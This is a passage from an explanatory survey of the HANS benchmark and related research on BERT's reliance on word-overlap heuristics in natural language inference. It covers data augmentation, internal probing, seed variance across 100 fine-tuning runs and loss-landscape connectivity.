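For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that produce entailed pairs, where the heuristic gives the right answer, and five that produce non-entailed pairs, where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the thirty templates. One template pairs the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N₁ and N₂ are nouns, P is a preposition and V is a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". They kept the three heuristics' sets separate, so no lexical-overlap hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words and no subsequence hypothesis is a constituent.

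Two controls make the results easier to interpret. First, McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, with doctors, lawyers and senators who see, help and mention one another. Otherwise, given a premise that a student read a book, a model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. Second, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in all the relevant constructions. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but it would be unfair to expect a model to classify this pair correctly if its training data contained "believed" only with a simple object.

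HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" is often unclear for its sentences. For example, if "the judge helped the actor" is true, the actor may also have helped the judge, but people would usually take the sentence to imply that the actor did not. If a three-label model answers "neutral" or "contradiction", its answer counts as non-entailment.

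A model that follows the heuristics perfectly gets every entailed pair right and every non-entailed pair wrong, so it scores 50% overall, the same as random guessing. The informative result is therefore the difference in accuracy between entailed and non-entailed pairs.

### What BERT and three older models did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes words in sequence; SPINN, which receives a parse tree of each sentence; and BERT-base.

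| | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI test set | 72% | 77% | 67% | 84% |
| Entailed: lexical overlap | 99% | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| Entailed: subsequence | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Entailed: constituent | 97% | 99% | 93% | 98% |
| Not entailed: lexical overlap | 1% | 1% | 2% | 16% |
| Not entailed: subsequence | 2% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Not entailed: constituent | 3% | 1% | 11% | 16% |

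All four models answered "entailment" for nearly every example. BERT did somewhat better than the others on two of the three heuristics, but its successes came from a few templates. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, and 0% on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers". It scored 39% on conjunctions where the hypothesis did not follow, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists". But it also rejected 23% of the conjunctions where the hypothesis did follow, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" paired with "The secretaries saw the actors". Part of its higher score on conjunctions therefore came from answering "entailment" less often for that construction, whether or not the hypothesis followed.

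No single heuristic fully explains BERT's errors. Given a sentence like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time, but never rejected "The lawyer danced". It also did better on constituent cases than on subsequence cases, although the constituent heuristic is narrower. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence templates may be harder, or that BERT learned a broad heuristic with some exceptions.

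These scores come from one fine-tuning run of BERT, and other runs of the same procedure can give very different results on the lexical-overlap cases. Later work still found the same overall failure. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI with three seeds and got an average HANS score of 52.4%. RoBERTa-base averaged 74.5%.

### Is HANS a fair test?

McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to crowdworkers and to three linguists who did not know the project. The linguists averaged 97% and the crowdworkers 76%, even after excluding 105 of the 200 crowdworkers for failing simple control questions. Crowdworkers had scored 92% on MNLI in another study, so HANS is harder for people than MNLI. Some HANS sentences resemble ones that psycholinguists use because readers misunderstand them. For example, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the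 attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin.

But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of pairs, scoring 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed pairs. BERT scored nearly 100% on entailed pairs and about 12% on non-entailed pairs, a gap that difficulty alone would not produce.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* compares HANS with non-entailed pairs from MNLI in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. BERT-base scored 12.9% on the non-entailed HANS pairs but 82.5% on the MNLI pairs. For RoBERTa-large, the scores were 56.2% and 93.6%. The paper's explanation is that HANS combines high overlap with constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "probably". A low HANS score may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the construction as well as reliance on overlap.

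The objection is right about the size of the problem, since a model that always took high overlap for entailment could not score 82.5% on those MNLI pairs. However, those pairs are an easier test of the heuristic, because up to a fifth of the words in the hypothesis can be new, and a single new word such as "never" may reveal the answer. Unfamiliar grammar also can't explain BERT's worst result, which was 0% on swaps involving sentences as simple as "The doctors visited the lawyer."

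Ravuru and Srivastava tested for shortcuts in ordinary MNLI pairs. Their program uses a language model to propose surface patterns and keeps those that correlate with a label. Another language model then rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using something that the edit removed. On BERT, this test confirmed nine of ten patterns, including all three versions of word overlap. In a manual check of 100 rewritten pairs, 94 had kept their label. The measured effects are upper limits because an edit can change more than the intended pattern, but they suggest that BERT's reliance on overlap isn't confined to artificial sentences.

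### Is the training set or the model at fault?

McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's failure more to MNLI than to the model's capacity. Other research had found that BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Fine-tuning on a much smaller corpus probably didn't erase this ability, so BERT most likely still had the information it needed for the swapped sentences, but it had not learned from MNLI that the information mattered for inference.

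To test this, the researchers added 30,000 new pairs, made from the same thirty templates, to MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Decomposable Attention (DA) still scored only 26% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. This is a limit of the model's capacity, because DA ignores word order and so can't tell "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors".

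However, a perfect score on familiar templates could reflect memorisation. In five further experiments, McCoy and colleagues withheld six of the thirty templates from the added pairs and tested the model on those six. BERT's results were very uneven.

| Withheld template | Correct label | MNLI only | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | not entailed | 0% | 100% |
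| Prepositional phrase, lexical overlap | not entailed | 25% | 97% |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors" → "The artists saw the authors" | not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" → "The doctors resigned" | not entailed | 0% | 17% |
| Conjunction, lexical overlap | not entailed | 39% | 8% |
| Passive | not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| Passive | entailed | 100% | 0% |

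BERT evidently learned something about word order that applied to new constructions. The two passive rows show that it could also learn a new shortcut from the examples added to remove the old one. When McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives, the only passives among the added pairs were non-entailed, and BERT apparently learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". In a separate experiment, they withheld the non-entailed passives and kept the entailed ones, and BERT wrongly labelled every withheld pair as entailed.

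The added pairs also improved BERT's accuracy on sentences from outside HANS, though less reliably. One existing test set contains comparisons in which swapping "the cat" and "the dog" reverses the meaning. On its non-entailed examples, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones, perhaps because HANS sentences are mostly short.

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested the same argument with far fewer examples. If BERT doesn't represent the necessary syntax, it should need many examples of each construction, and learning one construction should hardly help with others. If it represents the syntax but doesn't use it, a few examples of one construction should help with several. Min and colleagues swapped the subject and object of sentences from MNLI. For example, they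 paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair as non-entailed. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training set. The table gives BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs.

| HANS cases | None added | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
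| Prepositional phrases (lexical overlap) | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clauses (lexical overlap) | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passives | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All subsequence cases | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All constituent cases | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

With 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT stopped confusing subjects with objects and improved greatly on constructions the added pairs did not contain. Its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. These results strongly support the view that BERT already had much of the relevant syntax. Accuracy on entailed lexical-overlap pairs fell from 96% to 77%, so some of the improvement came from answering "entailment" less often. But randomly shuffled sentences with random labels, which carry no information about syntax, produced no improvement.

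Passives were the exception, because adding passive sentences didn't help even on passives, where accuracy was 1% with the largest set. Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have left BERT with a poor representation of this construction. If so, training can correct it, because BERT got the passives right after McCoy and colleagues trained it on all thirty templates, with 1,000 passives of each label.

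Tu and colleagues instead deleted increasing numbers of non-entailed training pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell until most pretrained models were close to 50%, no better than a BERT trained on MNLI without pretraining. Deleting equal numbers of random pairs had no such effect. So pretrained models do learn from the few non-entailed pairs with high overlap in MNLI, but slowly. When they fine-tuned BERT-base for up to 20 passes over the data instead of the usual three, MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes, while HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. HANS accuracy averaged 62.5% over five seeds, compared with the 53.8% they cite for the original HANS experiment.

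In practice, these experiments justify blaming the training set, because changing a tiny part of it changes the rule that BERT learns. But BERT's design may still matter. The original MNLI is compatible with using syntax and very nearly compatible with using overlap, so BERT's tendency towards overlap is an inductive bias. Min and colleagues remark that a person would be unlikely to ignore syntax, even if overlap worked well on every example they had been given. SPINN, which received parse trees, did better than DA and ESIM on the harder subsequence and constituent cases after training on the same data.

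### When and where the heuristics appear inside BERT

HANS scores don't show whether BERT's preference for overlap is already present after pretraining. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) looked for the heuristics inside the 24-layer BERT-large. They fine-tuned it on between 25 and 16,000 MNLI pairs, all entailments or contradictions. Then they tried to predict the correct answer from its internal representations with two *probes*, simple classifiers that take a layer's numbers as input.

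Each probe receives two versions of a pair, one stating that the hypothesis follows from the premise and one stating that it doesn't. The supervised probe, a logistic regression, learns from labelled examples which version is true. The unsupervised probe, called Contrast-Consistent Search, gets no labels. It looks for a direction in the representations along which the two versions have opposite values, as they should if one is true and the other false. If a probe does well on MNLI pairs and badly on HANS pairs, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux take the difference as a measure of the heuristics' influence. At layer 23, accuracy was as follows:

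| Fine-tuning data | Supervised, MNLI | Supervised, HANS | Unsupervised, MNLI | Unsupervised, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MNLI pairs | 59% | 67% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 MNLI pairs | 58% | 68% | 53% | 51% |
| 1,000 MNLI pairs | 71% | 70% | 69% | 53% |
| 8,000 MNLI pairs | 73% | 58% | 70% | 51% |
| 16,000 MNLI pairs | 86% | 72% | 65% | 51% |
| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS pairs | 83% | 83% | 84% | 65% |

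Before fine-tuning, the supervised probe scored 59% on MNLI and 61% on HANS. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the heuristics are absent after pretraining and appear once fine-tuning uses more than about 1,000 examples. They found the same pattern, with higher scores, in pretrained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

The first part of this conclusion needs qualifying. A heuristic is a rule for doing a task, so a network that has not yet learned the task can't really have one. But pretraining might still make overlap easier to learn than syntax, and comparing probe scores would not detect that. The claim that reliance keeps growing with more data also needs qualifying, since the supervised gap at layer 23 was 15 points after 8,000 examples and 14 after 16,000.

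The 72% in the fifth row is more informative. The fine-tuned model's answers on HANS were at chance, but a supervised probe recovered the right answer from its representations well above chance. This fits the argument that BERT keeps relevant information but fails to use it. However, the probe was trained on labelled HANS pairs, which come from only thirty templates, so it may have learned some of the distinctions itself. The unsupervised probe could not learn them this way, and it stayed near 50% on HANS unless fine-tuning had included HANS pairs.

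In the models fine-tuned on 8,000 and 16,000 MNLI pairs, the supervised gap was largest in the last five layers and peaked before the final one. After 16,000 examples, it was 27 points at layer 21 and 18 at layer 24. Late layers are also important in GPT-2. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, some containing planted actors' names that always went with one sentiment. Planting names in 0.3% of the training reviews lowered accuracy by 33 points when a name conflicted with the review. The effect ran mainly through a few late *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. Copying the relevant activations from a review with a planted name into the same review with a neutral name reproduced more than half of the name's effect on accuracy.

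*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that in image classifiers, no single layer is responsible for either picking up the cue or losing the real feature. BERT's heuristics may also be spread across more layers than the probes suggest. Up to layer 19, the supervised probe scored at most 61% on MNLI, so a large gap between MNLI and HANS could not have appeared in those layers. They may already compare the words of the two sentences in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

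## One hundred fine-tunings of the same BERT model

BERT's score of 0% on HANS examples with swapped subjects and objects came from a single fine-tuning run. One run can't show whether the failure came from BERT and MNLI or from an unlucky random seed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-base model on MNLI 100 separate times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the classifier's starting weights, which are about 2,300 of the model's 110 million weights.

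### Equal on MNLI, far apart on HANS

The 100 models were almost interchangeable on MNLI. Their accuracy on 9,815 held-out sentence pairs ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two models gave different labels to about 7% of the pairs, far below the 32% possible if their errors never overlapped. All 100 models were right about 6,526 pairs and wrong about 526. Some of those 526 seem to be mislabeled in the dataset, and others require counting or knowledge such as the length of a forearm. In a few, the premise and hypothesis share many words, but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. In one of these, a man leaves one animal behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals.

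On HANS, the same models differed enormously. The table gives their accuracy on non-entailed pairs.

| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All lexical overlap** | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
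| **All subsequence** | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| **All constituent** | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The earlier 0% on swaps was the lowest result in a very wide range. With another seed, the same procedure could have produced a model that got two thirds of the swaps right, and researchers would naturally have concluded that BERT can usually tell who visited whom.

But on much of HANS, accuracy hardly varied between runs. No run got more than 14% of the subsequence cases right or more than 4% of the passives. Accuracy was also between 0% and 3% in every run for sentences like "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned", paired with "The doctors resigned". Some other constituent cases varied much more than the constituent average suggests. When the hypothesis was the clause after "unless" ("The senators ran"), accuracy ranged from 14% to 70%. When it was a reported statement, as in "The tourists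 said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker", accuracy ranged from 2% to 42%. How much the runs differed therefore depended on the particular construction, and the three heuristics are only a rough guide to it.

Some of the variation probably comes from models answering "entailment" less often. However, every run accepted at least 93% of the entailed lexical-overlap pairs, including the run that rejected 55% of the non-entailed ones, so that run was distinguishing between the two kinds.

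Researchers had seen similar variation in artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment with 50 networks that learned to replace symbols. The networks consistently scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but between nearly 0% and over 90% on one set of unfamiliar inputs. Unlike MNLI, such tasks are ambiguous by design, because their designers deliberately leave certain examples out of the training data.

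McCoy and colleagues propose that the runs differ because the training loss has many *local minima*, settings of the weights that no small change can improve. If training is equally likely to reach many of them, small differences in initialisation and in the order of the training examples decide where a run ends up. They suggest that models with stronger inductive biases, or training sets that cover more constructions, would reduce the variation. They also note that children hear very different sentences but arrive at much the same grammar. The experiment measured only the finished models, so the role of local minima was a conjecture.

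### Why scores on test sets like HANS are unstable

The test set may exaggerate the differences between runs. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained eight kinds of model ten times each on SNLI and MNLI combined, then tested them on twelve inference test sets designed to expose particular weaknesses. For BERT-base, the standard deviation between runs was 0.24 points on MNLI, 1.51 on HANS and 3.76 on a test of numerical reasoning.

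The small HANS figure is compatible with the range of 5% to 55% because Zhou and colleagues averaged over all 30,000 HANS pairs, and only a sixth of those are the volatile non-entailed lexical-overlap cases. In the 100-run experiment, accuracy on those cases had a standard deviation of 12 points, which by itself adds about 2 points to the standard deviation of the overall score.

Within a single run, accuracy on MNLI rose smoothly, while accuracy on HANS and the numerical test fluctuated. Choosing the checkpoint with the best MNLI score is therefore almost no help in finding one that does well on the other two tests.

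To find the source of the instability, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of the accuracy into two parts. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run labels example $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ examples,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j).$$

The first part comes from examples that flip between right and wrong independently. It shrinks as the test set grows, because independent flips tend to cancel out. The second part comes from examples that flip together, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't reduce it. If a thousand examples always flipped together, the test would be no more stable than a test with one example. The table gives the square root of each part for BERT-base, in percentage points.

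| Test set | Total | Independent part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SNLI pairs that are hard from the hypothesis alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

HANS scores vary because whole groups of examples change together. Individual HANS examples are no more erratic than individual MNLI examples. Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS examples in their original order and found that the correlated examples formed blocks that matched the templates.

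Results were correlated even between some sentence pairs from different templates. In one example, the first pair has the premise "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited", which entails "The author encouraged the lawyer". The second has the premise "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager", which doesn't entail "The senators supported the manager". The covariance between the two was 0.278, the highest value possible with ten runs, which means that five runs got both pairs right and the other five got both wrong.

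Zhou and colleagues think the instability is inevitable when repetitive test sets are used on models that haven't securely learned the construction. They recommend more varied test sets, several runs per model, and reporting both parts of the variance. They also used 80% of HANS to choose each run's best checkpoint, then tested it on the remaining 20%. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. Different seeds therefore produce different models, even with ideal checkpoint selection.

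This account explains why a difference between two models can have such a large effect on their HANS scores, but the difference is still real. A model that follows a rule should treat all sentences from one template alike, so a test of rules should produce correlated answers. Because of this correlation, a 50-point gap on HANS is weak evidence of the size of the gap on ordinary text, where any one construction is much rarer.

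### Is the variation noise from finite test sets?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the variation between ordinary training runs is luck on a particular test set rather than a difference in quality. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At the longest training time, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Those runs had happened to get a few more borderline pictures right, and this luck did not carry over to new pictures.

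To estimate the real variation, Jordan subtracts what independent errors would produce on a test set $S$ with $n$ examples:

$$\hat\sigma^2_S = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_S$ is a run's error rate on the test set, $\mathrm{err}_i$ is 1 if the run gets example $i$ wrong, and the variances are over runs. On CIFAR-10 this reduces the standard deviation from about 0.15 points to 0.033.

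The expression in brackets is the covariance part of the formula Zhou and colleagues use, so their figures show how much the objection applies to each dataset. On MNLI, independent errors account for 56% of the variance between BERT runs. The small differences between the 100 models are thus largely noise, which if anything strengthens the claim that the models are equally good on MNLI. On HANS, independent errors account for less than 0.5% of the variance.

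The same check is possible for the swaps in the 100-run experiment. With 1,000 pairs and an average accuracy of 19%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{1000}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}.$$

The observed standard deviation was 17 points.

Jordan explicitly exempts cases like this one. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test pictures but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan does not settle why the variation was larger on sketches.

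A weaker version of the objection still holds. Jordan's formula measures how much the models would differ on an unlimited number of examples like those in the test set, which for HANS means examples from the same thirty templates. Nobody wrote a second set of templates for the same constructions and checked that the same runs did well on it, so some of the difference between runs may come from how well each one happened to suit these particular templates.

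In newer and larger language models, differences between seeds can also exceed the benchmark's sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports repeated fine-tunings that varied only the data order and the starting weights of the small added component being trained. Results varied between runs by about twice the ±3.4-point sampling error implied by the benchmark's size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five fine-tunings of the same model for each setting. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed.

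The source of randomness may matter little. In long training runs on CIFAR-10, Jordan changed only one starting weight, multiplying it by 1.001. The resulting network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Training can magnify almost any tiny difference. The effect was weaker in short runs, so it may also be weaker in BERT fine-tuning, which is short.

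The effect of the fine-tuning seed also depends on the pretrained model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) fine-tuned seven small Transformers, networks of the same general type as BERT, on a new kind of geometry problem about cities, using 14 seeds for each model. The test combined cities from regions that the fine-tuning data had kept apart. The seed made a large difference only for pretrained models of borderline ability, while clearly good and clearly bad models stayed that way. BERT-base could be borderline for subject–object swaps and clearly bad for passives, but this is speculation from a very different task.

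### Straight lines between models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same 100 models and tested whether they really occupy separate minima. A trained model is a list of 110 million weights, which can be treated as a point in a space with 110 million dimensions. Between two models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ lies a straight line of intermediate models:

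$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = \tfrac12$, every weight is the average of the two originals. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on 512 MNLI validation pairs in steps of a tenth along each line. Two models are *linearly connected*, and belong to the same *basin*, if the loss never rises along the line between them. Otherwise, a ridge of higher loss separates them.

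An existing measure of the ridge is *barrier height*. It is the greatest amount by which the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the line exceeds a straight-line blend of the losses at the two ends:

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big]$$

This can miss a ridge in the middle of a line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. No point is above 0.50, so the barrier height is zero, although there are clearly two valleys with a ridge between them. Juneja and colleagues therefore define the *convexity gap* as the greatest barrier height on any part of the line:

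$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\beta\le\gamma\le 1}\mathrm{BH}(\theta_\beta,\theta_\gamma)$$

Here $\theta_\beta$ and $\theta_\gamma$ are the two ends of that part. In the example, the part from the second point to the fourth starts and ends at 0.40 and reaches 0.48, so the convexity gap is 0.08.

They first compared the five models that did best on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs with the five that did worst. The best models were well connected to one another, and so were the worst. The MNLI loss usually rose between a good model and a bad one. They then calculated the convexity gap for every pair among the 100 models and used a clustering algorithm to sort the models into two groups. The algorithm used no HANS data. Standard deviations are in brackets.

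| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| Non-entailed lexical overlap | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |

Juneja and colleagues conclude that the clusters follow different rules. Models in the smaller cluster behave as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words, so lexical overlap misleads them almost every time. Models in the larger cluster are sensitive to syntax, but they tend to rely on the constituent heuristic. As a result, the smaller cluster does better on the constituent cases. Because the subsequence cases separate the clusters poorly, the researchers describe the difference as one of syntax and not just word position.

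Neither cluster follows the intended rule, and an average of 30% is well below chance. Based on the averages and standard deviations in the table, the split between clusters accounts for only about 30% of the variance in lexical-overlap accuracy. Most of the rest is within the larger cluster. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is gradual, with models near the edge of the larger cluster behaving somewhat more like those in the smaller one.

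The basins are also less separate than they appear along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the clusters along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. The HANS loss rose in the middle of these paths, so the models there fit MNLI about as well as the trained models at either end but do worse on HANS. The near-optimal set therefore seems to be a continuous region containing many heuristic models, and fine-tuning ends in some parts of it much more often than in others.

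Within the smaller cluster, the HANS loss often fell substantially partway between two models. That basin contained better models than any that training had produced there, although a lower loss didn't always bring higher accuracy.

### Paraphrases and the PAWS test

To see whether the pattern was specific to inference, Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT 100 times on Quora Question Pairs (QQP). QQP contains 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, each labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. Word overlap is a strong cue here too. About 1,000 of the pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

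The stress test for this shortcut is PAWS, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, wanted pairs with nearly identical words but often different meanings, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" They generated them in two ways:

- A program exchanged words or names of the same grammatical type within a sentence. It kept the result if a language model rated it nearly as probable as the original. Most of these pairs are not paraphrases.
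- Another program translated sentences from Wikipedia into German and back, which often changed the word order but kept the meaning. About 95% of these pairs are paraphrases.

Annotators corrected or rejected unnatural sentences produced by swapping. Five people then judged each pair, and Zhang and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed. PAWS has 108,463 pairs, including 12,665 made from Quora questions.

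A BERT model trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the Quora part of PAWS. Only 31% of the pairs in that part are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have done about as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the PAWS score to 85% without lowering the QQP score. A model that ignores word order did not learn from the added pairs, just as the order-blind model in the HANS experiments could not learn to recognise swaps.

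The 100 QQP models also formed two clusters, and cluster membership again predicted performance on the stress test, PAWS. The average F1 score (a measure that combines missed paraphrases with false ones) was 43.6 in the larger cluster and 42.4 in the smaller. This tiny difference supports the claim that different basins are associated with different behaviour, but it is much smaller than the gap on HANS.

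On a third task, judging whether English sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 models shared one basin. The remaining model did best on sentences from linguistics papers outside the training sources, but a single model is very weak evidence.

### Do longer runs escape?

Juneja and colleagues clustered the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to check whether those in the smaller cluster simply needed more training. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, while models deep inside either cluster moved further in as training went on. The researchers conclude that basins trap some runs and that connections between models early in training may predict which rule a run will end up with.

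This finding seems to conflict with Tu and colleagues' result that BERT's average HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth pass over MNLI. Both results can hold if most runs improve within their basin while a few stay stuck. But the QQP models trained for only three passes, so the study can't show that the stuck runs would stay stuck through ten.

### Are the clusters only better and worse models?

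The MNLI averages in the cluster table differ by only half a point, but that is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. The gap could mean that the smaller cluster simply contains slightly worse models, which do worse on everything. Juneja and colleagues raise this possibility and give several arguments against it.

1. The clusters overlap less on HANS than on MNLI. Even the best model in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on lexical overlap, compared with 1.0 on MNLI.
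2. Models with higher MNLI accuracy tend to do *worse* on the non-entailed constituent cases, which general quality wouldn't explain.
3. In the grammaticality task, the outlying model had an ordinary score on the usual test and an exceptional one on the unfamiliar sentences.

The first argument is weak. If we compare averages instead of extremes, MNLI separates the clusters more clearly than HANS does (2.5 standard deviations against 1.9). The difference is even greater for the QQP models (7.0 for QQP against 2.4 for PAWS), and Juneja and colleagues concede that PAWS may not capture what distinguishes those basins. The second argument is better. A complication on the other side is that they measured the barriers and the ordinary accuracy on the same validation set, which may have tied the clusters too closely to that accuracy.

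The safest evidence for underspecification is therefore the variation within the larger cluster. Its 88 models have almost the same MNLI accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but their accuracy on lexical overlap has a standard deviation of 11 points.

### The contrast with image models

The two clusters were surprising because earlier work on images had found only one. Juneja and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Neyshabur and colleagues, in which image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network were linearly connected. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that researchers commonly observe linear connections when models share an early part of their training, or when someone has first rearranged the models' weights to match. The 100 BERT models share their entire pretraining and still have barriers between them.

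Juneja and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. An image classifier may be able to rely on local textures and curves, while the structure of a sentence affects the whole sentence at once. Or the image experiments may use settings where early training is so simple that every run moves toward the same basin. Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models works well for images but less well for text, perhaps because the average of two text models can fall on a ridge of high loss.

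A barrier between two models may be an artifact of symmetries in their weights. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes a network's weights but not what it computes. Juneja and colleagues looked for such permutations within BERT's attention heads and found none, but permutations are only one kind of symmetry. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first demonstration that matching the weights can connect independently trained transformers came in 2025 and used a broader class of symmetries. Nobody seems to have tried that method on the 100 BERT models. Later work does support the link between barriers and behaviour. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Lubana and colleagues, in which a lack of linear connection indicated that two models relied on different attributes of the input.

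The clusters are also specific to this model and fine-tuning procedure. RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, did better on lexical overlap and formed no clear clusters, though the barriers between its runs were about as high. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network, the convexity gaps became much smaller and the clear split disappeared. Accuracy on lexical overlap changed only slightly, so the shortcut remained even without the barriers.

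### Several rules inside one model

A single fine-tuning run can even produce equally good models that follow different rules. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and then pruned it 12 times, each with a different random seed. Each time, they searched for attention heads they could switch off while keeping the predictions close to the full model's.

With half of the components removed, every pruned version stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but accuracy on one set of HANS sentences with "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One version got 41.4% of the subject–object swaps right but only 18.0% of the "if" sentences, while another got 19.5% of the swaps and 50.2% of the "if" sentences. With 70% of the components removed, MNLI accuracy was still about 75%, but nearly every version failed on nearly all the HANS cases tested.

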